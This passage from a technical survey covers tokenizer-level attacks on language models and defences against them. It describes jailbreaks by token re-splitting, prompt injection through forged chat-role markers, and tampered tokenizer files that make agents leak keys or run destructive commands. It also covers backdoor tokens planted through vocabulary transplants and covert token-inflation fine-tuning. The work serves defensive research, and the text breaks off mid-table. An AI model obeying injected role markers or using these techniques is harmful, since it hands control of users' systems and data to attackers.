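The attacker has to give the model token IDs directly. The attack doesn't change the characters of the request, so if the attacker sends text, the tokenizer splits it in the canonical way and undoes the attack. *AdversariaLLM* points out that most companies that host models accept only text. The search also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which many of these companies restrict.

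Re-splitting is mostly available to people who run an open model on their own computers, and they have simpler ways to stop it refusing, such as removing the refusal direction or training it further. Re-splitting therefore gives most attackers little they didn't already have. Exceptions would be a hosted service that accepted token IDs, or a system in which an attacker could insert tokens after the user's text had been tokenized, as the prompt injection test assumes.

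### One vocabulary, or subword tokenization in general?

Geh and colleagues found this weakness in Gemma 2 as well as in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, whose vocabularies have a different origin from Gemma's, so it isn't specific to one vocabulary. It can arise whenever a vocabulary contains both whole words and their parts, as subword vocabularies do by design, and a model learns to refuse from only one of the possible ways to split a text. A purely byte-level vocabulary allows only one split, because each text has exactly one sequence of bytes.

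How much a model's performance drops when text is split differently seems to depend more on its training than on its vocabulary. Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 have closely related vocabularies and should split English in nearly the same way, yet OLMo lost four times as much of its score as Qwen under random splitting. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that training on varied splittings makes models more tolerant.

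How a tokenizer's vocabulary is built may affect a related weakness that attackers can exploit through text alone. In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) found that small changes to a text could mislead classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers, which build their vocabularies by merging, but not those with Unigram tokenizers, which start from a large vocabulary and prune it. They tested only nine classifiers, and the type of tokenizer depended on the model family, so another difference between the families could explain the result.

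A re-split prompt is a sequence of token IDs, so it is tied to a particular vocabulary much more closely than the general weakness to re-splitting is. The closest thing to a transfer test used LlamaGuard, a classifier that shares Llama 3's tokenizer. LlamaGuard missed 3% of AdvBench requests when they were split into canonical tokens and 16% when they were split in the ways Geh and colleagues had found on Llama 3. The splittings therefore kept some of their effect on a second model, but LlamaGuard is also a Llama model, so similar training could be the reason.

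A better test would use Llama 3 and Qwen, which share most of their English tokens but were trained separately. Researchers could find splittings of a request that succeed on Llama 3, look up the same pieces in Qwen's vocabulary, and compare Qwen's answers to these splittings with its answers to random splittings of the same request. The text would be identical, so any extra success on Qwen would have to come from the choice of tokens.

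## Can a user forge the tokens that mark a conversation's roles?

An attacker who can send only text can't choose how a tokenizer splits ordinary words, but in many open models they can produce a marker's reserved ID by typing its characters. The model then receives the same token it would have received from the server.

### From typed characters to a reserved ID

Suppose a model marks the start of each message with §turn§ (an invented marker), and its tokenizer reserves ID 90000 for it. The chat template writes this marker and a role name before every message. The tokenizer first looks for reserved strings in the assembled conversation, then passes only the rest to BPE. If a web page that the model reads also contains §turn§, the tokenizer could encode it in two ways.

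| Treatment of the typed marker | Token IDs |
|---|---|
| As the reserved marker | 90000 |
| As ordinary text ("§", "turn", "§") | 2107, 4881, 2107 |

Both sequences decode to the same characters, so they would be identical in a text log. If the model receives 90000, the rest of the web page can look like a new message from the user or the system.

The problem arises because the same function encodes both the template, which has to produce reserved IDs, and the messages, which should never produce them. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six markers in version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for running open models. vLLM converted all six into reserved IDs, both in user messages and in tool results.

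### Models that share the files share the opening

The reserved strings and their IDs come with the tokenizer. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, open models usually store the chat template in the tokenizer's configuration too. Every model that uses these files unchanged therefore has the same opening for forgery, whatever its size or training. Zhan and colleagues found only 67 distinct tokenizer configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. A developer who borrows only the vocabulary can write a new template with different markers, so that a string forged for the original model won't work in the same way.

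In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested how well forged markers transfer, using simulated agent tasks from AgentDojo, as Hofer and colleagues did. Wrapping a malicious instruction in the target's own template raised average success on six open models from 5.2% to 32.1%. On the largest Qwen3 model, the plain instruction worked 17.5% of the time. Success was 54.8% with Qwen's own template, 47.0% with Kimi-K2's similar one, and 19.2% with Grok-2's very different one. GPT-4o's template is secret, but gpt-oss has nearly the same vocabulary, and its template raised success on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%.

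A forged template thus transfers best to models that use a similar template. But changing the template changes both the text and the token IDs, so these results don't show which of the two the models respond to.

### An audit of 256 tokenizers

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, started with the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on a public site. They dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running the developer's own code. For all 256 remaining models, they found that some text in a user message could produce at least one of the reserved IDs that the template uses.

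Hugging Face's split_special_tokens option is supposed to prevent forgery by splitting typed markers into ordinary tokens. With the option on, 56.6% of the tokenizers still produced at least one reserved ID. The option covers only tokens that the configuration labels as special, and many developers add some of their markers to the vocabulary without that label. Most of these mark tool calls, tool results and the model's private reasoning, the parts of the template that agents depend on.

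The gap affected 85% of the 59 Qwen tokenizers and 72% of the 18 from DeepSeek, but none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Zhan and colleagues found the same gap for tool markers in 33 of their 67 configurations. Those 33 accounted for 255 of the 400 popular models, an average of about eight each.

### Markers that no text can produce

Yang and colleagues propose keeping the reserved IDs but removing every string that leads to them. The software makes a copy of the tokenizer and empties the table of reserved strings in it. This copy encodes all the messages. The software also fills in the template with placeholders instead of messages, finds the markers that the template itself wrote, and inserts their IDs directly. If E(t) is the set of IDs the copy produces for a text t, and C is the set of reserved IDs, then

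E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t.

An attacker can't get around this with an unusual spelling, because the copy can't convert any spelling into a reserved ID. Yang and colleagues also generated 16,415 variations on real markers, with changes such as different capitals or extra spaces. Standard tokenizers produced a reserved ID for 27.3% of them, compared with 5.1% when the option was on and none under the new method.

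The guarantee depends on reserved IDs coming only from the table. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, found that five of Kimi-K2's tool markers are in its main vocabulary, so ordinary merging could produce them. That tokenizer needs an extra rule forbidding those five IDs.

On prompts without an attack, the method produced the same tokens as standard tokenization. It also leaves every character of a message in place, unlike filters that delete or replace markers. To measure how much such filters hurt performance, Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or edit markers in a block of text, as a programmer working on a chat system might. Accuracy was 59.9% with the new method, between 2% and 24% with three filters, and 8.5% with standard tokenization, where copying an end-of-turn marker ends the model's answer.

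### When removing the ID makes an attack stronger

Unforgeable IDs don't necessarily stop the attacks. Yang and colleagues tested five open models on 296 items from three tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage. Each text contained an injected instruction to output a fixed, harmless code, and the attack succeeded if the code appeared in the answer. One version of the instruction told the model to disregard everything earlier, and the other was presented as a verification step.

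The "disregard" version of the attack succeeded 62.5% of the time on average without any markers. A forged user turn raised this to 99.9% with reserved IDs and 92.8% with the same markers as ordinary text. With misspelled markers, which never produce a reserved ID, the attack succeeded 93.0% of the time. The appearance of a marker therefore added about 30 percentage points, and the reserved ID added only about 7 more. In the "verification" version, the reserved ID made no clear difference.

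Surprisingly, removing the reserved token IDs from a forged system message but keeping its text raised the average success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%.

| Model | No markers | Forged system message, reserved IDs | Same text, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.1% | 8.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 25.7% | 90.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0% | 0.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 100.0% | 71.3% |
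| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 62.5% | 46.9% | 68.0% |

On the first three models, the forged message with reserved IDs did worse than the bare instruction, so the genuine markers hindered the attack. Without the IDs, the instruction stayed inside the user's message, where these models were more likely to follow it. On Llama and Ministral, the instruction with look-alike text also worked better than the bare instruction. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, which the average hides. Yang and colleagues tested the forged system message with only one of the two injected instructions, so the size of the rise could easily differ with another.

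It's unclear why genuine markers hindered the attack. In the example published for Llama, an empty user turn follows the forged system message, and the model may have responded to that empty turn. Even so, a model evidently doesn't need the reserved ID to treat text as a new message, because it has learned to recognize what a message boundary looks like, even in ordinary tokens.

Removing the reserved IDs can make a forged message less or more likely to succeed, depending on how the model was trained. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of another model that differ only in how they separate instructions from data. On the version with no special separation, removing the IDs lowered the success rate of a forged system message from 98.0% to 66.6%. On a version that adds a learned role signal to every token, removing them raised the rate from 20.6% to 63.2%. The attack never succeeded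 on the third version, with or without the reserved IDs.

### Where the reserved ID does matter

Reserved IDs mattered much more when a sentence in the system message told the model to treat the user's text as data. On Llama, that sentence cut the bare instruction's success to about 4%, but a forged user turn still worked 98.3% of the time with reserved IDs and 50.0% without them. On Ministral, the corresponding figures were 0%, 99.0% and 23.3%. For a forged tool result on Qwen, removing the IDs reduced success from 53.4% to 0.7%. The sentence had almost no effect on gpt-oss-20b, with or without the IDs.

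Zhan and colleagues found that the encoding of forged markers had a large effect on agents that read a malicious tool result. They kept the text identical and changed only how the markers were encoded. Because splitting a marker adds tokens, they split ordinary words elsewhere in the comparison prompts to make the lengths equal. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool.

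| Model | Reserved IDs | Same text, ordinary tokens | No markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

The two studies got opposite results on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the IDs from a forged system message raised success by 65 points in the first study and lowered it by 58 in the second. The forged text in the second study also reopened a user turn, so an empty turn can't fully explain the first result. A more likely reason is that the forged text was in a user's message in the first study and in a tool result in the second. User messages normally contain instructions, so an attacker there gains little from a genuine boundary and may do worse with one. A genuine marker is more useful in a tool result, which is supposed to be data, because it is strong evidence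 that the data has ended.

The attack on Llama can work without the marker's own ID if the vector in its place is close enough to one the model has learned to treat as a boundary. Replacing the marker's vector with the average of the vectors for its ordinary pieces gave a success rate of 58.4%, compared with 96.1% for the vector of a different reserved token and 98.4% for that of the nearest ordinary token. An attacker can exploit this with text alone. When Zhan and colleagues blocked the reserved IDs and searched for other spellings, the best ones came within 2 to 12 percentage points of the original success rates. On three of the four models, these spellings used ordinary tokens with vectors close to the reserved ones.

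Qwen3-8B depends more on the text, apparently because it infers the forged turn while reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the attack's success rate without the reserved IDs fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had tested the same model earlier and found that splitting the markers had no effect. It measured the probability of the malicious tool call, which was close to 100% both before and after the split. Zhan and colleagues used the same kind of splitting but counted successful attacks, and found a drop of 54 points.

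### How models infer who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace the problem to how the model internally represents the conversation. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for five roles and trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to recognise the role from the model's internal vectors. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

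The probe nevertheless responded to style. In one conversation, the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked it as user text. In four models, user-style text inside a tool result still scored 76% to 88% as user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model represents "has this role's markers" and "sounds like this role" in much the same way, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

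The scores also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the malicious command stayed the same and only its framing changed. The success rate rose from 2% among the attempts that scored lowest as user text to 70% among those that scored highest. Some framings may have been more persuasive for other reasons, so this correlation doesn't prove that role confusion causes the attacks to succeed. An experiment with forged reasoning provides stronger evidence. Rewriting the forged text to keep its argument but remove the model's characteristic style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

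They also found that text scored lower as system text the later it came in a conversation, and inserting genuine system markers didn't change this. A late system message may therefore carry little authority even with the right token IDs, which may help explain why the forged system messages were weak.

Style can't be the whole explanation, because Zhan and colleagues saw large effects without changing style or wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models combine both kinds of cue in different proportions. When asked who had sent a piece of text, Gemini 3.6 Flash was often misled by fake markers but hardly ever by content, while GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content.

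They also explain why training doesn't fix this. In a small network they designed, the weight given to a role name depends on

(follows a real marker) + η × (follows an imitation),

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. With η = 0 the network identifies every role correctly, and with η = 1 any imitation fools it. But if the training conversations contain no imitations, the second term is always zero and both networks give identical answers, so training has no reason to prefer the safe one. Training against one kind of deception needn't help with the other either. After fine-tuning against fake markers, Qwen3.5-27B was no better at resisting misleading content.

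### Hosted services

Services that host open models can have the same vulnerability as the models' own software. In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found signs that the chat services Poe and HuggingChat passed special tokens in users' messages through to Llama-3.1-8B. Deng and colleagues examined 942 commercial agents and reported more than 70 weaknesses that the vendors confirmed.

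The large closed models are vulnerable even to imitation role markers written as ordinary text. Edelman and colleagues hid requests in tool results, using these markers and a made-up continuation of the conversation. For comparison, they had the real user make the same requests, since a model may refuse or fail at some of them no matter who makes them.

| Model | Carried out for the real user | Carried out when injected | Ratio |
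|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

(The ratio above 100% is within the margin of error.)

These tests favoured the attacker because the software didn't escape the injected text. Escaping rewrites characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that they can't be mistaken for formatting. With escaped text in JSON, a common data format, the ratio was still 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Opus 5. In AgentDojo's default format, YAML, it was 87% for GPT-5.4, but the attack failed on Opus 5. All three companies have since released newer models. The attack doesn't need reserved IDs, so it can also transfer between models with different tokenizers, and fixing the tokenizer alone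 would not stop it.

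## Can a tokenizer file or a borrowed vocabulary carry an attack?

Besides attacking a model through its input, as with jailbreaks and forged markers, an attacker can supply or alter a component that other people build into their systems, such as a tokenizer file, a vocabulary or a fine-tuned model. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* points out that hundreds of derivative models may use one tokenizer. An altered copy on a public site could therefore affect everyone who downloads it or builds on it.

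### What one changed entry does

A tokenizer file usually contains the vocabulary (a list of strings and their IDs), the merge rules and the special tokens. It may also contain a normalizer, which standardizes text before the tokenizer splits it. The file is plain text, so anyone with write access can change it in a text editor. Assigning a different string to an ID changes the input the model receives, or the text its output is decoded into, without changing the weights.

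NVIDIA's example uses BERT, an older language model, and the instruction "deny all unauthorized users". In BERT's vocabulary, "deny" has the ID 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If someone changes the entry for "deny" to 3499, the model receives the IDs for "allow all unauthorized users". An altered file can also change the output, so that when the model correctly outputs 9772, the file turns it into "allow".

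Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) describe *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* as the first study of this risk. They either swapped two vocabulary entries or made the tokenizer insert an extra token next to a chosen word. In one example, a swap made a translation program call an unpopular president popular. In another, an inserted token made a model overlook a politician's name. They tested these attacks on nine models and three tasks without changing any weights.

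More recent demonstrations target agents. Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, changed the text of single entries in Phi-4's tokenizer file. The model produced the same IDs as before, but the programs acting on its output received different text. One change sent web requests through the attacker's server, and another turned a harmless command into a destructive one. A third paired every real tool call with a hidden one that sent out passwords and keys. Divyanshu works for HiddenLayer, which sells security products, and the post gives no success rates. But there is little reason to doubt that the attack works, because the substitution happens every time the model produces an altered entry's ID. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the change, since it doesn't rebuild the vocabulary.

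A shared tokenizer nearly guarantees that an altered tokenizer file will transfer between models, though it doesn't guarantee this for adversarial suffixes. The same altered file should work on the smallest and largest models of a family because both use the same IDs. However, two systems with the same vocabulary usually load separate copies of the file, so the attacker has to get the altered version into each. Someone who can change files on a company's server can often do worse things, and NVIDIA expects tampering to be one step in a longer attack. A more likely route is to upload a copy of a popular model, with the altered file, under a similar name.

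Verma and Zhang of Trend Micro, another security company, demonstrated this route in *When Tokenizers Drift* with a copy of TinyLlama, a small model. In a separate test, they altered the merge rules of five small models so that text split into more pieces. The number of tokens per character rose from 0.32 to between 0.64 and 0.73, which roughly doubles the computation needed to read a text and halves how much fits into the model's input. All five models use GPT-2's vocabulary, so this is closer to one test than five. Verma and Zhang write that a model with an altered tokenizer still answers normally, but they report no measure of quality. Users might well notice the change, since base models performed badly in Zheng and colleagues' tests when text was split in unfamiliar ways.

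### How a transplant builds missing embeddings

Developers sometimes give one model another model's vocabulary, for example to merge the two models or to handle a language more efficiently. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes replacing the 151,000-entry vocabulary of three small Qwen3 models with a Portuguese one of 49,000 entries. In a tokenizer transplant like this, a donor model supplies the new vocabulary and a recipient model keeps its other weights. The recipient has no embeddings for tokens that are only in the donor's vocabulary, so a program has to construct them.

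Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, do this without any further training:

1. If both models have a token, the recipient keeps its own embedding for it.
2. For a missing token, the program takes the donor's embedding and finds the shared token that matches it best. It then finds the best match for whatever is left over, and so on, recalculating all the weights each time. They recommend stopping after 64 shared tokens.
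3. The program applies the same weights to the recipient's embeddings of those shared tokens.

If d₁, d₂, … are the donor's embeddings of the chosen tokens and r₁, r₂, … are the recipient's, then

donor's embedding of the missing token ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

recipient's new embedding = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

This works well if one model's embeddings are roughly a rotated copy of the other's, because a rotation preserves weighted sums. The match is only approximate, and some abilities suffer. When Goddard and Fernandes Neto gave Mistral NeMo Llama 3's vocabulary, its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 64.5% to 62.2%, but its score on school maths problems fell from 55.9% to 14.6%. They attribute the drop in maths mainly to the two vocabularies splitting numbers differently.

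An attacker can exploit places where the match is poor. An invented two-dimensional example has two shared tokens, A and B, and a new token that the attacker has added to the donor.

| | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of A | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Embedding of B | (1, 0.4) | (−0.5, 1) |
| New token, 2A − 2B | (0, 0.2) | (3, −1) |
| Length of the new embedding | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Typical final vector | (4, 1) | (4, −1) |
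| Score of the new token | 0.2 | 13 |

The attacker writes only the vector (0, 0.2) into the donor. The transplant program computes the weights on A and B that reproduce it, 2 and −2, and applies them to the recipient. The weighted vectors almost cancel in the donor because A and B are nearly identical there, but in the recipient A and B point in different directions, so they don't cancel.

A token's score is the dot product of its output embedding with the model's final vector. A and B score 4.5 and 4.4 in the donor, and 3.5 and −3 in the recipient. If A, B and the new token were the whole vocabulary, the donor would generate the new token less than 1% of the time, and the recipient more than 99.9% of the time.

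### A token that stays silent until the transplant

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) carried out this attack on real models in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (titled *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* in its first version, from January 2026). Their attacker can add a token to the donor but can't change the donor's other weights, the recipient or the transplant program. All of these are public, so the attacker can calculate in advance what the transplant will produce. The attacker looks for weights that place the new token close to the recipient's average final vector and away from the main directions of the donor's final vectors.

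Liu and colleagues tested all 20 ordered pairs of five small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. They measured the share of answers containing the token and took the highest result from three sets of 256 prompts. In 10 pairs, the token appeared in at least half of the recipient's answers and at most 5% of the donor's. In four pairs, it appeared in fewer than 2% of the recipient's answers, so the attack's success depends heavily on which two models are paired. When they gave the token a randomly chosen embedding, even a very long one, it never appeared in the recipient's output in the two pairs they tried.

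An attacker can use one donor model against many recipients. Liu and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B as the donor and designed a different token for each of 13 recipients from five model families. On eight of the recipients, the token appeared in more than 99% of answers on average, while the donor never produced it in more than 3% of answers on any set of prompts. An attacker could put all 13 tokens into one donor, and a test with five tokens for five recipients worked. The attack also worked with three other transplant methods, CLP, WECHSEL and FOCUS. With the best settings, the token appeared in an average of 94%, 71% and 79% of the recipients' answers, respectively, and the donor rarely if ever produced it.

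The attacker chooses the token's text, which could be an insult, a hidden tag or nonsense that makes the model useless. In Ministral-3B with Gemma-2-9B's vocabulary, the token appeared in 97% of answers and made up about a quarter of the generated tokens. An automatic coherence score was 0.83, compared with 0.93 after a harmless transplant.

It is less clear that anyone would use an attacked model. In Qwen2-0.5B with Ministral's vocabulary, the attacker's token appeared in 98% to 100% of answers. But the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) rose from 18 to 43 after a harmless transplant and to 735 with the attacker's token, so an ordinary quality test would reveal that something was wrong.

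Liu and colleagues list six pairs in which a harmless transplant left the recipient usable and the attack affected at least 85% of answers. But at least four of these pairs consist of two Llama models or two Qwen models, which already have nearly the same vocabulary, so there would be little reason for a transplant. A more realistic case is Gemma-3-1B with the vocabulary of Gemma-2-2B. The token appeared in almost every answer, and perplexity was 50 after the attack, compared with 35 after a harmless transplant.

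The donor is much harder to recognise. Its benchmark scores barely changed, and a filter for unusual embeddings could not catch the new token without also rejecting many normal ones. Liu and colleagues also ran a scanner based on Land and Bartolo's indicators for under-trained tokens. The new token's direction didn't resemble that of unused tokens in any of the 20 pairs, but the scanner flagged its embedding as unusually short in five. Liu and colleagues dismiss these flags as noise, and each would be one among thousands, but they could still help someone who checks only the tokens that a donor has added.

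### What later training removes

Developers often fine-tune a model after a transplant. Liu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on three datasets, then checked how often Qwen2-0.5B, with Ministral's vocabulary, still produced the token.

| Fine-tuned on | General instructions | Maths problems | Programming tasks | Continuing Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 3% | 70% | 88% | 99% |
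| Programming instructions | 6% | 55% | 48% | 96% |
| Maths problems | 64% | 0% | 60% | 96% |

The token mostly disappeared from answers to prompts like those in the training examples but often remained in answers to other prompts. A developer who tests only on prompts like the training examples could wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

Fine-tuning suppressed the token more effectively in a second recipient, Qwen3-0.6B. After training on general instructions, the token appeared in 3% of answers to maths problems and 34% of answers to programming tasks, but still in 87% of Wikipedia continuations. Larger adapters also suppressed it more in Qwen2. These adapters leave the embedding tables unchanged, so the attacker's embedding remained. Full fine-tuning might work better because it also updates the output table, which would push this embedding away from the model's final vectors, as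 happens with unused tokens.

Merging the attacked model with a clean version of the same model didn't remove the attack. The clean version has no embedding for the new token, so the merging program copied the attacker's embedding unchanged. In the two pairs tested, the token still appeared in at least 99.6% of answers.

### Extra tokens from an unchanged tokenizer

An attack can also exploit the tokenizer without changing it. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a contractor who fine-tunes a model for a company and secretly trains it to use more tokens than necessary for ordinary text. The company pays for the extra computation on every request. The attack is in the weights, so the tokenizer file is identical to the original. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a dishonest provider overstates the number of tokens when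 billing customers.

The model's output is a non-canonical splitting of normal text. Wang and colleagues measure

inflation = tokens generated / tokens in the canonical tokenization of the same text.

In the toy vocabulary from the first section, a model that writes "lowest" as l-o-w-est instead of low-est uses four tokens rather than two, an inflation factor of 2.

They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers split into the smallest possible pieces. Inflation reached 4.11, but average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.9% to 72.4%, which a client might notice. They then used only about half of the possible extra splitting and rejoined the pieces in the order of the tokenizer's merge rules, which keeps common fragments whole. The training answers came from the original model, so the trained model had to learn a new way of splitting text but little new content.

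| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.9% | 80.4% | 2.46 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.3% | 81.6% | 2.23 |
| Falcon3-7B | 83.6% | 82.1% | 2.09 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68.7% | 75.4% | 1.99 |

All four models lost between 3 and 6 percentage points in maths, a larger loss than the averages show. OLMo's average rose because its score on a set of science questions increased from 51% to 71%.

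On 50 everyday requests, the altered Llama model generated 2.56 times as many tokens as the original and took 2.44 times as long, although its visible answers were about 10% shorter. Wang and colleagues applied five existing checks for attacks that waste computation. At least one check flagged 18% of the altered model's requests or answers, compared with 22% for the original, so the checks did not distinguish the attack from normal behaviour.

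But those checks look for strange prompts or repetitive answers. A company that runs the model itself can tokenize each answer again and compare the new token count with the number of tokens the model generated. The ratio between the two counts is 1.00 for the original models and about 2 for the altered ones, so a few answers should be enough to expose the attack. The company has to record the generated token IDs, which NVIDIA also recommends because a changed vocabulary entry may not show up in text-only logs.

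### Checking files, changes and new tokens

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Verma and Zhang recommend storing a hash of every tokenizer file and checking it both when building a system and when loading the model. NVIDIA also advises checking at runtime, because an attacker could change a local copy or redirect the program to another folder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds digital signatures, which show who published a file, and inventories of every component in a system.

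Hashes and signatures show that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest. The files will still match their hashes if the attacker publishes the donor model or if a contractor delivers a model altered with FragToken.

Comparing a tokenizer with its original can reveal more. A fine-tuned Llama model should normally have the same vocabulary, merge rules and normalizer as Llama, apart from a few added tokens, so a reviewer can examine every difference. Verma and Zhang also suggest tracking the number of tokens per character on a fixed set of sentences and investigating any change above 10% to 15%. This check would catch their altered merge rules but would miss a change to a single word.

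In NVIDIA's example, Land and Bartolo's test for unreachable tokens would show that token ID 9772 no longer has a string. But if an attacker gave "deny" and "allow" each other's IDs, every ID would still pass that test, and only a comparison with the original tokenizer would show the change.

Liu and colleagues recommend using varied prompts to measure how often the recipient model produces each token before and after a transplant. They also suggest giving the model an almost empty prompt. A healthy model should begin with common words, so a rare token near the top of its predictions is suspicious. A token that appears in half of all answers would be easy to find this way, but a small test might miss one designed to appear rarely.

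An attacker could use a spare slot in the donor's vocabulary instead of adding a token, so counting the entries would not reveal the change. If the donor is a modified copy of a well-known model, the developer can compare both its strings and its embeddings with those of the official release, and leave any unexplained tokens out of the transplant.

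## What can defences at the tokenizer do?

Besides checking the tokenizer's files, a developer can defend a model by replacing bad tokens, splitting text at random, rejecting text that splits into unusually short pieces, or choosing a different vocabulary. The clearest success is Yang and colleagues' method for stopping a user's text from producing reserved IDs, which works because the list of IDs to protect is short and known. The other defences fix real errors, often with little effort, but researchers have rarely tested them against attacks, and an attacker who knows about them can usually adapt.

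### Why deleting merge rules backfires

The simplest way to fix a glitch token is to stop the tokenizer from producing it. Tang and colleagues tried this on two models before they developed GlitchPatch. They deleted the last merge rule for every glitch token, so that the model received the same string as smaller tokens.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% | 40.73% |
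| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| Glitch tokens in the vocabulary, before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Glitch tokens in the vocabulary, after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

Normal tokens far outnumber glitch tokens, so the deletion broke more tokens than it fixed. In Llama, it fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300.

Undoing merges to fix glitch tokens also breaks some normal tokens, because tokens share merge rules. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also forms it as a step towards "Infrastructure". Without the merge that forms "rastructure", "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens, and the model fails a test on that word that it used to pass. Undoing further merges broke even more normal tokens and didn't consistently fix more glitch tokens.

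### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens after the tokenizer has finished, without changing the merge rules. A program looks up each token ID in a table, and if the ID belongs to a glitch token with a known replacement, it swaps in the IDs of other tokens that spell the same string. The program leaves "Infrastructure" unchanged because its final ID isn't in the table. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts. After the swap, it described the icon library of that name.

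Building the table takes four steps for each glitch token:

1. List the ways to spell its string with normal tokens, using at most eight extra tokens. Any normal entry may appear, whether or not the tokenizer's merge rules would lead to it.
2. Estimate how reliable each spelling is from how often its tokens, and its pairs of neighbouring tokens, cause errors. Keep the best eight.
3. Try these on the model. A spelling must pass three basic tests of repeating, spelling and counting. Twelve further prompts determine its score.
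4. Test the spelling with the highest score on four new prompts. If the model fails any of them, keep the original token.

With the default settings, the score of a spelling is

U = (prompts newly passed) / 12 − 2 × (prompts newly failed) / (prompts passed before) − 0.02 × (extra tokens) / 8,

and it has to exceed 0.05.

Suppose a model passes six of the twelve prompts with the original token, and two candidate spellings each use three tokens. With the first spelling, it passes five prompts it previously failed but fails one it used to pass, so U = 5/12 − 2/6 − 0.005, or about 0.08. With the second, it passes four prompts it previously failed and loses none, so U = 4/12 − 0.005, or about 0.33. Both spellings lead to ten correct answers out of twelve, but the program selects the second because the formula penalises new errors heavily.

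Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. It broke no normal tokens because it never replaces them. Replacing a glitch token could still disturb the surrounding text, but Tang and colleagues found little sign of this. Replacements occurred in 489 of their benchmark questions and changed the result on seven, five of them for the better.

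The careful search was necessary because simpler methods often failed. On three of the models, always splitting a glitch token into the two pieces from its last merge fixed only 38% to 44% of the tokens, and splitting it into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54%. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no alternative spelling.

Models that share a tokenizer still need separate tables, and a developer has to rebuild a model's table even after fine-tuning. Rebuilding a table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors. The method also changes only the input, so it doesn't help when a model generates a glitch token itself.

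### Repairs inside the model

Three other methods repair glitch tokens by changing what happens inside the model. The program in *GlitchProber* (2024) finds neurons whose activity is almost the same for all normal tokens, and corrects that activity when a glitch token disturbs it. Tang and colleagues' GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) trains a small LoRA adapter that switches on only when the input contains a known glitch token.

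The GlitchPatch paper compares all four methods. The last column shows how often three of the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests with a glitch token inserted.

| Method | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken, ten models | Slowdown | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | – | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 382 | about 9% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 182 | none | 8.8% |
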